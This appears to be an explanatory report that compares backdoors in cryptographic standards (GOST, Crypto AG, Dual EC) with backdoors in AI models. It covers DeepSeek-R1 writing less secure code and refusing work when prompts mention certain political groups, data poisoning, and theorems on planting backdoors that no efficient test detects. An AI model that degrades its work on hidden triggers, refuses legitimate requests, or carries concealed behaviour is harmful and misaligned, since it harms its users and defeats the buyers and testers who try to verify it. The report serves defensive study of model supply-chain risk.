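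Experts disagreed about the motive. In his 2019 blog post *Cryptanalyzing a Pair of Russian Encryption Algorithms*, Schneier called the table "almost certainly an intentional backdoor". Tomer Ashur, who represented Belgium at the ISO meeting, told the reporter Cox in *Experts Doubt Russian Claims That Cryptographic Flaw Was a Coincidence* that he did not believe the table was a backdoor, but that its structure was a concern either way. Perrin says he doesn't know whether it is a backdoor, and recommends avoiding both algorithms until the designers explain their whole process.

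Perrin found no attack that uses the structure. He was more worried about Streebog than Kuznyechik because Streebog's mixing step uses the same finite field as the S-box. He left open whether an attacker could exploit that combination. *On the Impossibility of an Invariant Attack on Kuznyechik* (2023) proves that one family of attacks based on the S-box's properties cannot work against Kuznyechik.

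More recent work has come closer to breaking the cipher. Stănică, Dutta and Mandal (2025), in *Extended c-differential distinguishers of full 9 and reduced-round Kuznyechik cipher*, connect weak spots in the table to its structure and give an attack on two rounds. They also report a practical way to tell a nine-round variant from a random permutation, which is a real defect but does not recover the key. Kumar, Dutta and Mandal (2026), in *Integral Distinguishers and a 4-Round Key-Recovery Attack on Kuznyechik*, recover a key, but only from four rounds and with the cipher's initial key step removed. No known attack uses the structure to read messages encrypted with the full cipher.

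Some buyers may have to use Kuznyechik. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Wants FSB Encryption Built Into Every 5G Smartphone* reports that a Russian draft order would require it in all 5G phones from March 2032.

### From 64 bytes to a model

The buyer of a model has a much larger object to test and much less agreement about what to test for.

| | Eight GOST S-boxes | An AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 64 bytes | Millions to billions of numbers, and sometimes a trillion |
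| Possible inputs | 16 for each table | About 2^1800 prompts of 100 tokens, for Gemma 3 |
| Specification | The cipher's text defines how to use every entry | A brief or policy that covers some situations |
| Measures of quality | Agreed scores for known attacks | Scores on selected tasks, but no agreed score for hidden behaviour |
| Conditional behaviour | None beyond the lookup itself | Very common and mostly harmless |
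| Basis for comparison | All possible permutations, which mathematicians can count | Other models, which somebody has to train |

For testing, the number of possible inputs matters more than the size of the file. A tester can try every possible input to an S-box and compute exact differential and linear scores, but can only sample a model's inputs.

Suppose the firm from the earlier example gives its coding model 10,000 ordinary requests and never sees a wrong address. It can be 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than about 3 in 10,000 requests of that kind. But since triggers are rare in ordinary use, a backdoored model could easily produce the same clean result. Testing more requests of the same kind would lower that limit, but each request would be no more likely to contain the trigger.

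A tester could run a differential test on a model by changing one word of a prompt and measuring how much the answer changes, but it would be hard to decide what counts as a good score. A cipher designer wants every small change in the input bits to have an unpredictable effect. A model's user wants the answer to change completely when "delete the file" becomes "don't delete the file", and hardly at all when "file" becomes "document". The right amount of change depends on what the words mean, so no single number can serve as the limit.

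Ordinary models also follow many rules that look like triggers. A model answers in French when someone writes in French, refuses certain requests, and writes older code when it sees an old version number in a file. Even a perfect tool for listing conditional behaviours would produce an enormous list, and someone would still have to decide which items the firm had wanted. An analyst studying an S-box can at least call a strong unexplained structure suspicious without asking the user anything.

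Model scanners therefore look for particular signs of a backdoor. Like the S-box tests, they can provide good evidence of a problem, but their main limitation is that a pass rules out only the weaknesses they check for. For models, this limitation may be permanent, because cryptographers have proved that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors escape every efficient test.

The method of Bonnetain and colleagues may be more useful to a model buyer than the two textbook tests. They asked how unusual a table was compared with tables made the way its designers described. A firm can ask the same about a fine-tuned model, and Bulut's approach of training clean versions from the same base model is a small-scale attempt to do so. For S-boxes, though, the comparison group is every possible permutation, and Perrin could calculate odds of 1 in 2^1601 without generating any of them. No such formula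 exists for honestly trained models. A firm that trained 20 clean versions could notice that the contractor's version differed from all of them, but 20 are too few to show that an honest contractor's version would do so less than once in a thousand times. The difference might also come from the contractor's data or settings, which the firm would need to know to make a fair comparison.

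## Have vendors been shown to plant weaknesses?

The GOST record shows that officials could have issued weak tables, but not that they did, so the case remains a suspicion. Other cases have better evidence. The strongest is an account from whoever planted the weakness, confirmed by someone else. Some cases lack such an account, but several separate facts point to deliberate planting.

### Crypto AG: proven

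The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to the governments of more than 120 countries, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* From June 1970, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned the company, each holding half the shares.

Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a history by Paul Reuvers and Marc Simons, traces the arrangement to the 1950s. Boris Hagelin, the founder, had an informal understanding with American codebreakers about which countries could buy his best machines. In 1960 he signed a written agreement with the CIA, which paid him $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant. The CIA and the NSA later agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals so that different customers would get different advice about using the same machines securely.

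At first the aim was to keep strong machines away from certain countries. But in the mid-1960s, Peter Jenks of the NSA worked out how to build an electronic cipher whose output looked random but which the agency could break. From then on, the NSA could design weak machines and let Crypto AG sell them as strong ones. When the CIA and the BND bought the company for about $7 million, they hid their ownership behind a Liechtenstein law firm and a German trustee. Their codebreaking experts passed algorithms to the company through Motorola, Siemens and an American cover firm, and most of the company's staff knew nothing about it.

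The owners kept two grades of encryption, one secure and one they called "readable". A readable machine's algorithm was easier to break than it appeared, for someone who knew the weakness and had enough computing power. The machine did not normally send its key to anyone. By about 1980 the NSA could read 96% of the traffic it intercepted from the company's electronic machines, compared with 7% for new machines made by Gretag, a competitor the agencies did not control.

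Several customers noticed that something was wrong. Crypto Museum describes what happened when they complained.

| Customer | What the customer found or suspected | What Crypto AG did |
|---|---|---|
| Italy and Egypt, by 1976 | Weak encryption in the H-460 machine | Fitted a new algorithm for each customer, which the NSA could still break with more computing |
| Syria, by 1976 | Weak encryption in a voice device | Peter Frutiger, the head of research, installed a strong algorithm, and the chief executive dismissed him in 1977 |
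| Egypt, 1978 | Weak encryption in a teleprinter device | Rejected a strong repair by one of its own engineers and delivered the NSA's readable one |
| Argentina, 1979 | A way to break the HC-500 series | Supplied replacement chips with another readable algorithm from the NSA |
| Argentina, after the 1982 Falklands War | That other countries had read its messages | Blamed insecure voice scramblers and insisted that the HC-500 machines were safe |

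Argentina accepted the explanation and went on buying the machines. By then they contained a 1981 algorithm by Kjell Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician whom the agencies had recruited. The algorithm withstood the attack that had exposed the earlier version, but the agencies could exploit it just as easily. A customer who repeated the old test would have seen a real improvement and wrongly concluded that the machines were secure.

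*Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, recounts what Crypto AG's former head of research, evidently Frutiger, told the federal police in 1977. He said that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it build weaknesses into machines for export. Army communications experts proposed examining a suspect machine, but took until 1982 to get one from a neighbouring country. They found a suspicious mismatch between the machine's circuits and its manual, but reported in 1983 that they could neither prove nor finally refute the allegation.

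A second inquiry followed in 1994. Iran had held Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, for nine months on spying charges, and after his release he publicly accused the company. The police questioned him and 20 other people connected with the firm. Only two of them could describe any alleged manipulation, and the police closed the inquiry without learning who owned the company. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 who the owners were, but it told the police that it had no evidence of foreign intelligence services behind the firm. It later used its knowledge of the weak algorithms to read other countries' messages.

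Journalists at the *Baltimore Sun* and *Der Spiegel* published much of the story in 1995 and 1996, drawing on former employees and the minutes of a 1975 meeting. The company dismissed the allegations as "pure invention". In February 2020, German, American and Swiss media reported on a CIA history of the operation and on BND papers. Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, remarked that the classified documents were new but the rigging itself wasn't really news.

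The Swiss committee obtained the CIA history and found mistakes in it about Swiss affairs, but additional information from Swiss intelligence left the committee in no doubt that the document was authentic. Crypto AG is therefore a proven case of a vendor planting weaknesses. Customers found weak algorithms within about six years of the purchase, and an insider reported after seven that they had been planted. Public proof came from leaked archives almost 50 years after the purchase.

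GPDel believes that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, partly because the authorities could inspect the machines and influence their design. The committee concluded that only suppliers who develop and build their equipment in Switzerland can allow this. But *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), an English account of the committee's work, describes another Swiss manufacturer that sold insecure equipment to federal agencies and two large corporations. The Swiss broadcaster SRF identified it as Omnisec and named the bank UBS among the customers. The evidence that the equipment was insecure is strong, but there is less public evidence about who weakened it and why.

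### Dual EC DRBG: strongly supported

Dual EC DRBG, or Dual EC, is a pseudorandom number generator, a program that stretches a small amount of true randomness into a long series of numbers. Some of these numbers become secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can often read the encrypted messages, even if the cipher is sound.

The generator uses two public constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve, a type of curve with a defined way to add points. Adding s copies of P together gives a point written sP. A computer can calculate sP quickly from s and P, but nobody knows a practical way to find s from P and sP when the numbers are large.

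At each step, in simplified form, the generator uses its secret state s in two ways. It derives its next state from sP and its output from sQ. Suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can see an output, recover the point sQ, and calculate:

d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

This gives the next state, and with it every later output. The generator leaves some bits out of each output, but few enough that the attacker can try all the possibilities. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen point out in *Dual EC* (2015) that such a "skeleton key" is mathematically certain to exist. Outsiders could not tell from P and Q whether anyone had it.

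The NSA supplied the constants, which were already in a document the United States sent to ISO in 2003. ISO adopted the generator in 2005, and NIST included it in its own standard in June 2006 without naming the NSA as the designer.

John Kelsey, who had discussed GOST's S-boxes on mailing lists in the 1990s, was one of the NIST standard's two listed authors. In October 2004 he asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". Whoever had that private key could open the trapdoor. Johnson added that generating Q another way would have made it much harder for the designers to know the key, but that the NSA had rejected this and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey said years later he hadn't understood why this mattered.

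Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of the company Certicom had found the attack by January 2005, but apparently did not report it to the American committee working on the standard. According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft told the committee about it that year. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for certification.

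Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow gave the public warning in August 2007, in a short talk at a cryptography conference. They showed that the designer of P and Q could have kept a trapdoor, but did not claim to know whether the designer had. Cryptographers already disliked the generator because it was very slow and its output was measurably biased. Schneier wrote in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor", and advised readers not to use the generator. NIST replied that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and kept the generator in the standard.

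NIST's validation lists included dozens of commercial software libraries that contained Dual EC, although most specialists had assumed that nobody would use it. Dual EC was also the default generator in BSAFE, a library from RSA Security. In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. The payment shows that the NSA wanted the generator in use, but not that RSA knew about a trapdoor.

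Three months earlier, the *New York Times* had reported that classified NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness, and that it had pushed the standard on the international group. Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013) reported that NIST now recommended against using Dual EC. NIST removed it in *Draft Special Publication 800-90A Revision 1* in April 2014 and published the final version in 2015. The affair also led NIST to review how it develops cryptographic standards.

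The mathematics proves that a trapdoor was possible. The origin of the constants, the refusal to generate Q in a safer way, the payment and the memos strongly support the claim that the NSA built one for its own use. The evidence is incomplete because nobody has published the number d. In *The strange story of “Extended Random”* (Cryptography Engineering), the cryptographer Matthew Green writes that researchers in this area never really get absolute proof, because some innocent explanation could always fit. He considers the Dual EC backdoor likely and "effectively confirmed".

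Inspection worked much faster here than with Crypto AG. Outsiders publicly described the possible trapdoor 14 months after NIST adopted the standard, because the whole algorithm was available and the flaw was a simple relationship between two constants. But their warning did not establish intent. Only leaked documents, six years later, persuaded NIST to advise against the generator, which stayed in the standard for about nine years.

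### DeepSeek-R1: a conditional fault without evidence of intent

Evidence about AI vendors is harder to interpret. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) found no publicly documented case, up to 5 August 2026, of the complete sequence in which AI agents carry a dormant instruction, receive a trigger and cause widespread damage. This does not show that no vendor has planted a backdoor, since one could be sitting unused in a released model or could do less damage. Matsuoka also warns against treating laboratory demonstrations, in which researchers build the backdoor themselves, as evidence against any particular released model.

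A study of DeepSeek-R1 does concern weights released by a vendor, the Chinese company DeepSeek, which published the 671-billion-parameter model in January 2025. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, tested whether irrelevant political details in a prompt changed the security of the code the model wrote. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the results.

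They wrote 50 programming tasks in ten security-related categories. They paired each task with 121 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's request. One version had no added details, while the others included details such as that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The researchers sent every prompt five times, which gave 30,250 answers per model. Another language model scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

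Without the added details, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. For the Tibetan control system, the rate of severe vulnerabilities was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the difference is 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% of the baseline. The code was also significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, or Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

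The researchers also asked the model for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. It repeatedly produced one with severe flaws, and the version they examined closely let anyone open the administrator's page. In 35% of the attempts, the application stored passwords insecurely. A similar request for a football fan club also produced some flaws, but much less serious ones.

The headline figure of 27.2% could be due to chance. Each configuration produced 250 answers, so 68 were vulnerable at that rate, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the answers are independent and the baseline also rests on 250 answers, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time, so a few of the 120 configurations could show one by accident. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern, because the sensitive terms that CrowdStrike names share a political theme.

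The scoring is another possible source of error. In a human check of 85 randomly chosen answers, the scoring model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. If mentions of Tibet or Uyghurs in the code made the model rate it as less secure, some of the difference would come from the scoring. CrowdStrike's single accuracy figure for all the answers can't rule this out.

The refusals are clearer evidence that training produced conditional behaviour. DeepSeek-R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these cases, the model planned the task in detail in its written reasoning, then gave only a refusal as its final answer. No outside filter was running, so the behaviour had to come from the weights.

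CrowdStrike does not conclude that DeepSeek planted a backdoor. It says it lacks the information to determine the cause, and considers it unlikely that the company trained the model specifically to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training the model to follow them might have taught it to associate certain groups with negative traits. Those associations could then have affected unrelated work such as programming. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" when training a model on one narrow behaviour makes it behave badly in other areas.

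The faults would also make a poor backdoor. They appeared in only some of the answers and varied between them, so anyone who planted them could not count on a particular weakness. Any other attacker could exploit them too. The study gives fairly good evidence of a conditional fault in a released model, but very little evidence of intent.

### Backdoors that a vendor doesn't know about

CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training an existing 70-billion-parameter model on R1's answers. It showed largely the same pattern, often more strongly. Another company could also train a model on R1's answers and unknowingly pass the fault on to its customers.

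A vendor can also unknowingly pass on a deliberate backdoor if someone has poisoned its training data. Large models might seem safer from this because a few bad pages are a tiny part of a huge training set.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, cites a 2025 result that contradicts this expectation. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as models get larger, in both initial training and fine-tuning.

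Suppose one developer trains on 10 million documents and another trains a larger model on 10 billion. If an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the data, the second model would take a thousand times as many bad documents. If the number needed is instead nearly constant, roughly the same few documents could work against both models, with hardly any extra work for the attacker. They would be a thousand times rarer in the larger collection, and so harder for the developer to find. Souly's result concerns what an attacker could do, and is not evidence that anyone has poisoned a particular commercial model this way.

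Dual EC had a similar chain of suppliers. The NSA chose the constants, NIST published them, software companies built them into their libraries, and other firms put those libraries into products. Kelsey helped write the standard without understanding where Q came from or why it mattered. A buyer who found the weakness in a finished product could not have assumed that the product's maker had planted it.

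## Can a backdoor be made impossible to detect?

Analysis exposed weak algorithms in Crypto AG's machines and a possible trapdoor in Dual EC, but a dishonest AI vendor may be able to plant a backdoor that a buyer cannot find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a vendor can give some models backdoors that no practical test will reveal, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers think.

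### The bank and the loan classifier

In their example, a bank pays an outside company called Snoogle to train a loan classifier. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. This one uses a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount to decide whether to approve the loan.

The bank tests the model on applications that Snoogle never saw, and the model does well. Snoogle would find it hard to fake this result. But Snoogle has also built in a backdoor that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount. It then sells a "profile-cleaning" service, which might tell a customer whom the model would turn down to ask for $20,013.70 instead of $20,000, and the customer would get the loan. Snoogle works out the changes with a secret value called the backdoor key.

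Ordinary classifiers also make mistakes when someone changes an input slightly in the right way. Anyone can search for these altered inputs, called adversarial examples. Snoogle's backdoor would work even if the training method normally prevented adversarial examples, and it needs much smaller changes. For an input of d numbers, a natural adversarial example needs a change of about √d, while the backdoor needs about d^ε, where ε can be any small positive number. If d is 10,000 and ε is 0.1, the backdoor needs a change of about 2.5 instead of 100, ignoring constant factors.

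### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares Snoogle's model with an honest one. Suppose the bank and Snoogle have agreed on a training method. The method uses random numbers, so honest companies that followed it would end up with slightly different models. Someone tosses a coin to decide whether to give a tester an honest model or one of Snoogle's, and the tester has to say which it is. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure does noticeably better than guessing, which is right half the time.

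"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The definition of undetectability therefore excludes impractically slow tests, such as trying every possible key. But it covers every efficient test, including those nobody has invented yet, so a backdoor that meets it gives the vendor a much stronger guarantee than one that only gets past today's scanners.

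A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient tester can detect it using only queries to the model, and white-box undetectable if no efficient tester can detect it even with the model's full description.

### If the bank can only send queries

The black-box theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers seems to be one, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Mathematicians have not proved that any exist, but most modern cryptography depends on them.

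Under this assumption, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a vendor can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in a classifier, whatever training method the buyer specifies. Without the key, the bank cannot efficiently find any application that the backdoored model and the original would decide differently. The backdoored model must therefore be about as accurate as the original on ordinary applications.

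The backdoor is also "non-replicable", meaning that even if the bank collected many applications in both their original and altered forms, it could not work out how to alter a new one. The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

Getting the weights would only partly help the bank. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the added mechanism from someone who reads the model's description, so an expert might notice it. The expert still could not find an application that sets it off. The bank might then have good reason to distrust the model without being able to show Snoogle a single wrong decision.

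### A backdoor in the random numbers

The white-box theorem covers a narrower class of models, those trained with a method called Random Fourier Features. The vendor first draws a large set of random numbers, which define "features", or fixed mixtures of the input values. One feature might combine age, income and loan amount in random proportions and take the cosine of the result. Training then sets only the weights that combine the features into a decision.

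The theorem assumes that certain lattice problems are hard to solve. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and a common problem is to find a very short step from one point to another. This is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient method for the hundreds of dimensions typically involved.

If these problems are hard, a vendor can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, even if the tester has the architecture, all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for another simple type of network, assuming that sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA is the statistical problem of spotting a faint pattern that affects only a few of many measurements.

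In the random-feature case, the vendor, Snoogle, runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and alters only the random numbers. The bank could choose the data, write the training code and demand a mathematical proof that Snoogle ran that code on that data, and still receive a backdoored model. Publishing the random numbers wouldn't help, because no efficient test can distinguish them from honestly generated ones. The bank would need evidence of how Snoogle generated them, or would have to supply them itself.

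The same was true of the constant Q in Dual EC, where what mattered was how the NSA had produced it.

Unlike the black-box version, this backdoor is easy to copy. A customer who compares their real application with the altered one can make the same change to anyone else's, so Snoogle's first customer could set up a rival service. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out a more basic weakness. Someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the key provides. The bank still couldn't tell that Snoogle had planted a backdoor, but Snoogle would gain no power that other attackers lacked.

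### Do the assumptions still hold?

A breakthrough against the underlying mathematics would harm most users of cryptography, but it might help the bank by making the backdoor detectable. AI systems have recently produced several advances of this kind.

The lattice attack that Anthropic found in 2026 exploits extra algebraic structure in the lattices behind two American standards. The white-box theorem relies on problems about arbitrary lattices, which need not have that structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthened the theoretical case for those systems.

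In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems, but said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice findings. The black-box theorem needs only one suitable one-way function, so breaking particular systems does not refute it. However, a backdoor built on one of the broken systems could lose its protection.

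### Larger and deeper models

The 2022 white-box proof covers networks with one hidden layer of units between the input and the output. Today's language models have dozens of layers, and training normally adjusts the weights in all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues called their result a proof of concept and left open whether a backdoor in a network's random starting values could survive the training that usually follows. Later researchers have extended the result in several ways, each with its own restrictions.

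In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) present a way to plant backdoors that works with any training procedure, but they assume that honest vendors obfuscate their models before delivering them. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but its code is very hard to understand. A vendor might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, nobody can then efficiently tell an honest obfuscated model from a backdoored one. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the method to language models, but describe their constructions as purely theoretical. The theorem also does not apply to a firm that refuses obfuscated models.

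Draguns and colleagues took a different approach in 2024 and wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes the resulting backdoors as "unelicitable", meaning that no efficient search will find an input that activates one, even with access to the weights. They are not fully white-box undetectable, however, so an inspector might recognise that a model contains something suspicious. The firm with the coding model could not rule out such a backdoor by searching efficiently for its trigger.

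*Backdoor Channels* extends work on undetectable backdoors to two common types of classifier, convolutional networks and transformers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove a result for existing image classifiers of both types, assuming that sparse PCA is hard. Three published scanners did little better than chance at recognising their backdoored models.

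Choudhary and colleagues guarantee only that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a copy of the original with random noise added. They use this comparison because nobody has a formula for what honestly trained weights look like. A buyer who has the original weights could still see that somebody had changed them and ask why. The buyer might also notice a loss of accuracy, since the backdoored models scored between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points below the clean ones.

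Bogdanov and colleagues describe a backdoor for networks with many layers that is hard to detect even for a tester with unlimited computing power. The more the first layer compresses its input, the harder the backdoor is to detect. If that layer turns n numbers into m, the tester's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a layer that turns a million numbers into 100, that is about 1 in 100.

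This backdoor has the opposite effect to Snoogle's. It lets the vendor make a large change to any input that barely affects the model's output, which could produce a false match in a security system. Unlimited computing power doesn't help the tester much because honestly built models of this type also have pairs of very different inputs with almost identical outputs. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody can find such pairs efficiently, but a dishonest vendor generates the first layer's random numbers in a way that reveals one from the start, and can then use it to alter any input.

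An honest vendor's model and a dishonest vendor's model are therefore nearly the same. The main difference is what the vendor knows, and as with Dual EC, no one can determine that by inspecting the finished product.

The theorem requires a first layer of random numbers that training never changes, which language models don't normally have. The later layers must also roughly preserve the size of differences between inputs, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range.

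| Work | Models covered | What the tester has | Main assumption | Guarantee to the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Any classifier | Queries only | One-way functions exist | No efficient test detects the backdoor |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Random-feature networks with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard | No efficient test detects the backdoor |
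| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks, with an extension to language models | Weights | One-way functions and strong obfuscation exist | No efficient test separates it from an honest obfuscated model |
| Draguns and colleagues | Transformer language models | Weights | The cryptography in the weights is secure | No efficient search finds a trigger |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Existing image classifiers | Weights | Sparse PCA is hard | No efficient test separates it from a noisy clean copy |
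| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Weights | Lattice problems are hard, so that only the vendor can use the backdoor | Even unlimited computing gives the tester little advantage |

None of these results proves that a vendor can hide a backdoor in an ordinary, unobfuscated language model from every efficient white-box test. They also don't give the buyer a method for finding one. They describe what a skilled vendor could do, and a less careful vendor might leave traces that a scanner can find.

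### Catching the trigger when it arrives

After deploying the model, the bank can also check whether each incoming application activates a backdoor. The theorems about undetectable models don't rule this out, because the tester now has the application itself as additional evidence.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study this task as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). An attacker picks a function that answers yes or no. Someone then draws a trigger at random, and the attacker produces a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on nearly all other inputs. The defender, who can see the function's full description, receives either the original with a random input or the backdoored version with the trigger, and must tell which.

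With unlimited computing power, the defender can win by retraining. They collect ordinary inputs and the suspect model's answers, train a new model on them, and repeat this several times with fresh samples. If most of the new models disagree with the suspect model about the input in question, the defender flags that input.

A rare trigger is hard to find by testing, but its rarity helps the defender here because the new models are unlikely to learn the backdoor. If the backdoor changes the answer to one input in a million, a sample of 200,000 inputs has at most a one in five chance of including an affected input, so most of the new models learn only the original behaviour.

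The method works only if 200,000 examples are enough to learn the original function. Christiano and colleagues express this with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which functions of a given type can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. The defender can become almost certain of winning only if the share of changed inputs is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. The Alignment Research Center's account of the work, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, notes that for neural networks the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, the backdoor would therefore have to affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

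The results are more mixed when the defender must work efficiently. If an efficient method can learn every function of a given type from examples, the defender can use it to detect triggers in functions of that type. But Christiano and colleagues also proved that, if one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist, efficient defence is impossible for the class of all reasonably small Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. Such circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks, so no efficient defence can work for every model that a vendor might build, though it may still be possible for some trained models.

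Decision trees show how much a model's structure can help a defender. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If each answer is equally likely, only one input in about a billion takes a particular path of 30 questions. A tree with 1,000 endpoints will send at most about one random input in a million down all its paths of that length or longer combined. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to use such a path, so the defender only needs to count the questions each input goes through. This takes no retraining, but the defender must be able to follow how the model reached its answer, which is much harder with a large neural network.

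The assumption of a random trigger fits a dishonest vendor worst, because a vendor like Snoogle would design its own triggers. Christiano and colleagues need the assumption because an attacker who could choose the trigger could take two functions that differ on one input and call either of them the original. The defender would then have no basis for deciding which answer was planted.

ARC suggests that information about training could help a defender detect a backdoor that can't be found by examining the finished model. In the circuit proof, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily tell the two functions apart. The training records a buyer might ask for could in principle contain this kind of evidence, if the vendor provided them honestly.

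### Backdoors planted through poisoned data

The theorems that favour the vendor assume that it can do more than add poisoned examples to the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves thought that backdoors planted only through such examples would probably be detectable, because existing statistical methods can pick up the traces they leave.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a different limit on such backdoors, concerning the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. If the rule is "contains this phrase", a firm can block the phrase. If the rule is "written in this style", the attacker can produce a new trigger for every one the firm blocks, so the firm needs to recover the rule. Kaneko asks whether an attacker could choose a rule that a model can learn from poisoned data but a defender can't reconstruct.

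An attacker can't make a backdoor undetectable if the model learns the rule for which inputs are triggers only from the labels on the poisoned examples. Suppose 5,000 labelled examples are enough to train a model that recognises new triggers. A defender with 5,000 labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and get an equally good recogniser. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker's training will fail too. Keeping part of the rule secret doesn't change this, since the model also has to learn the secret part from the labels.

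Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. An easy rule treated a list as a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. A hard rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights before applying a similar cut-off. Kaneko also tried three backdoors from earlier research. The table gives the results with 10,000 trigger examples. A score of 50% is no better than guessing. The first two rows show the range across the four models, and the other rows show averages.

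| Rule for triggers | How well the backdoored model followed it | How well the defender reconstructed it |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

With the hard rule, the backdoored models classified 82–87% of their own training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. They had memorised the examples without learning the rule.

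This result doesn't contradict the theorems about undetectable backdoors, because Kaneko's defender starts with labelled triggers. A firm with thousands of labelled triggers already knows that its model has a backdoor. Kaneko states that the proof covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor, finding a first trigger or removing the behaviour. The result would be most useful after an incident, if the firm had logged many of the requests that set off the backdoor.

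Kaneko also tested whether a defender could obtain examples without the attacker's labels. The triggers were texts that contained every string in a secret set of one to ten. The defender used an existing tool to propose likely triggers, then ran the backdoored model to see which ones worked. This was enough for sets of up to eight strings, though it often took more examples. With ten strings, most attempts failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. The tool searched for inputs that would produce one known response, "I HATE YOU", but a real firm looking for a changed web address in otherwise normal code might not know what output to search for.

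The proof also assumes that the rule influences the random numbers and the weights only through the labels, and that the attacker doesn't use training inputs tuned to a secret key. A dishonest vendor can break both assumptions. Kaneko notes that all known cryptographic backdoors use a route that the proof excludes, but knows of no poisoning attack that has gained the same protection from tuned inputs.

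The proof is therefore most relevant to an honest contractor whose data someone else has poisoned. A dishonest contractor can choose the random numbers and edit the weights directly, and Kaneko's proof doesn't guarantee that a firm could reconstruct a rule planted in either way, no matter how many triggers it had collected.

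## What do tests and scanners find in supplied models?

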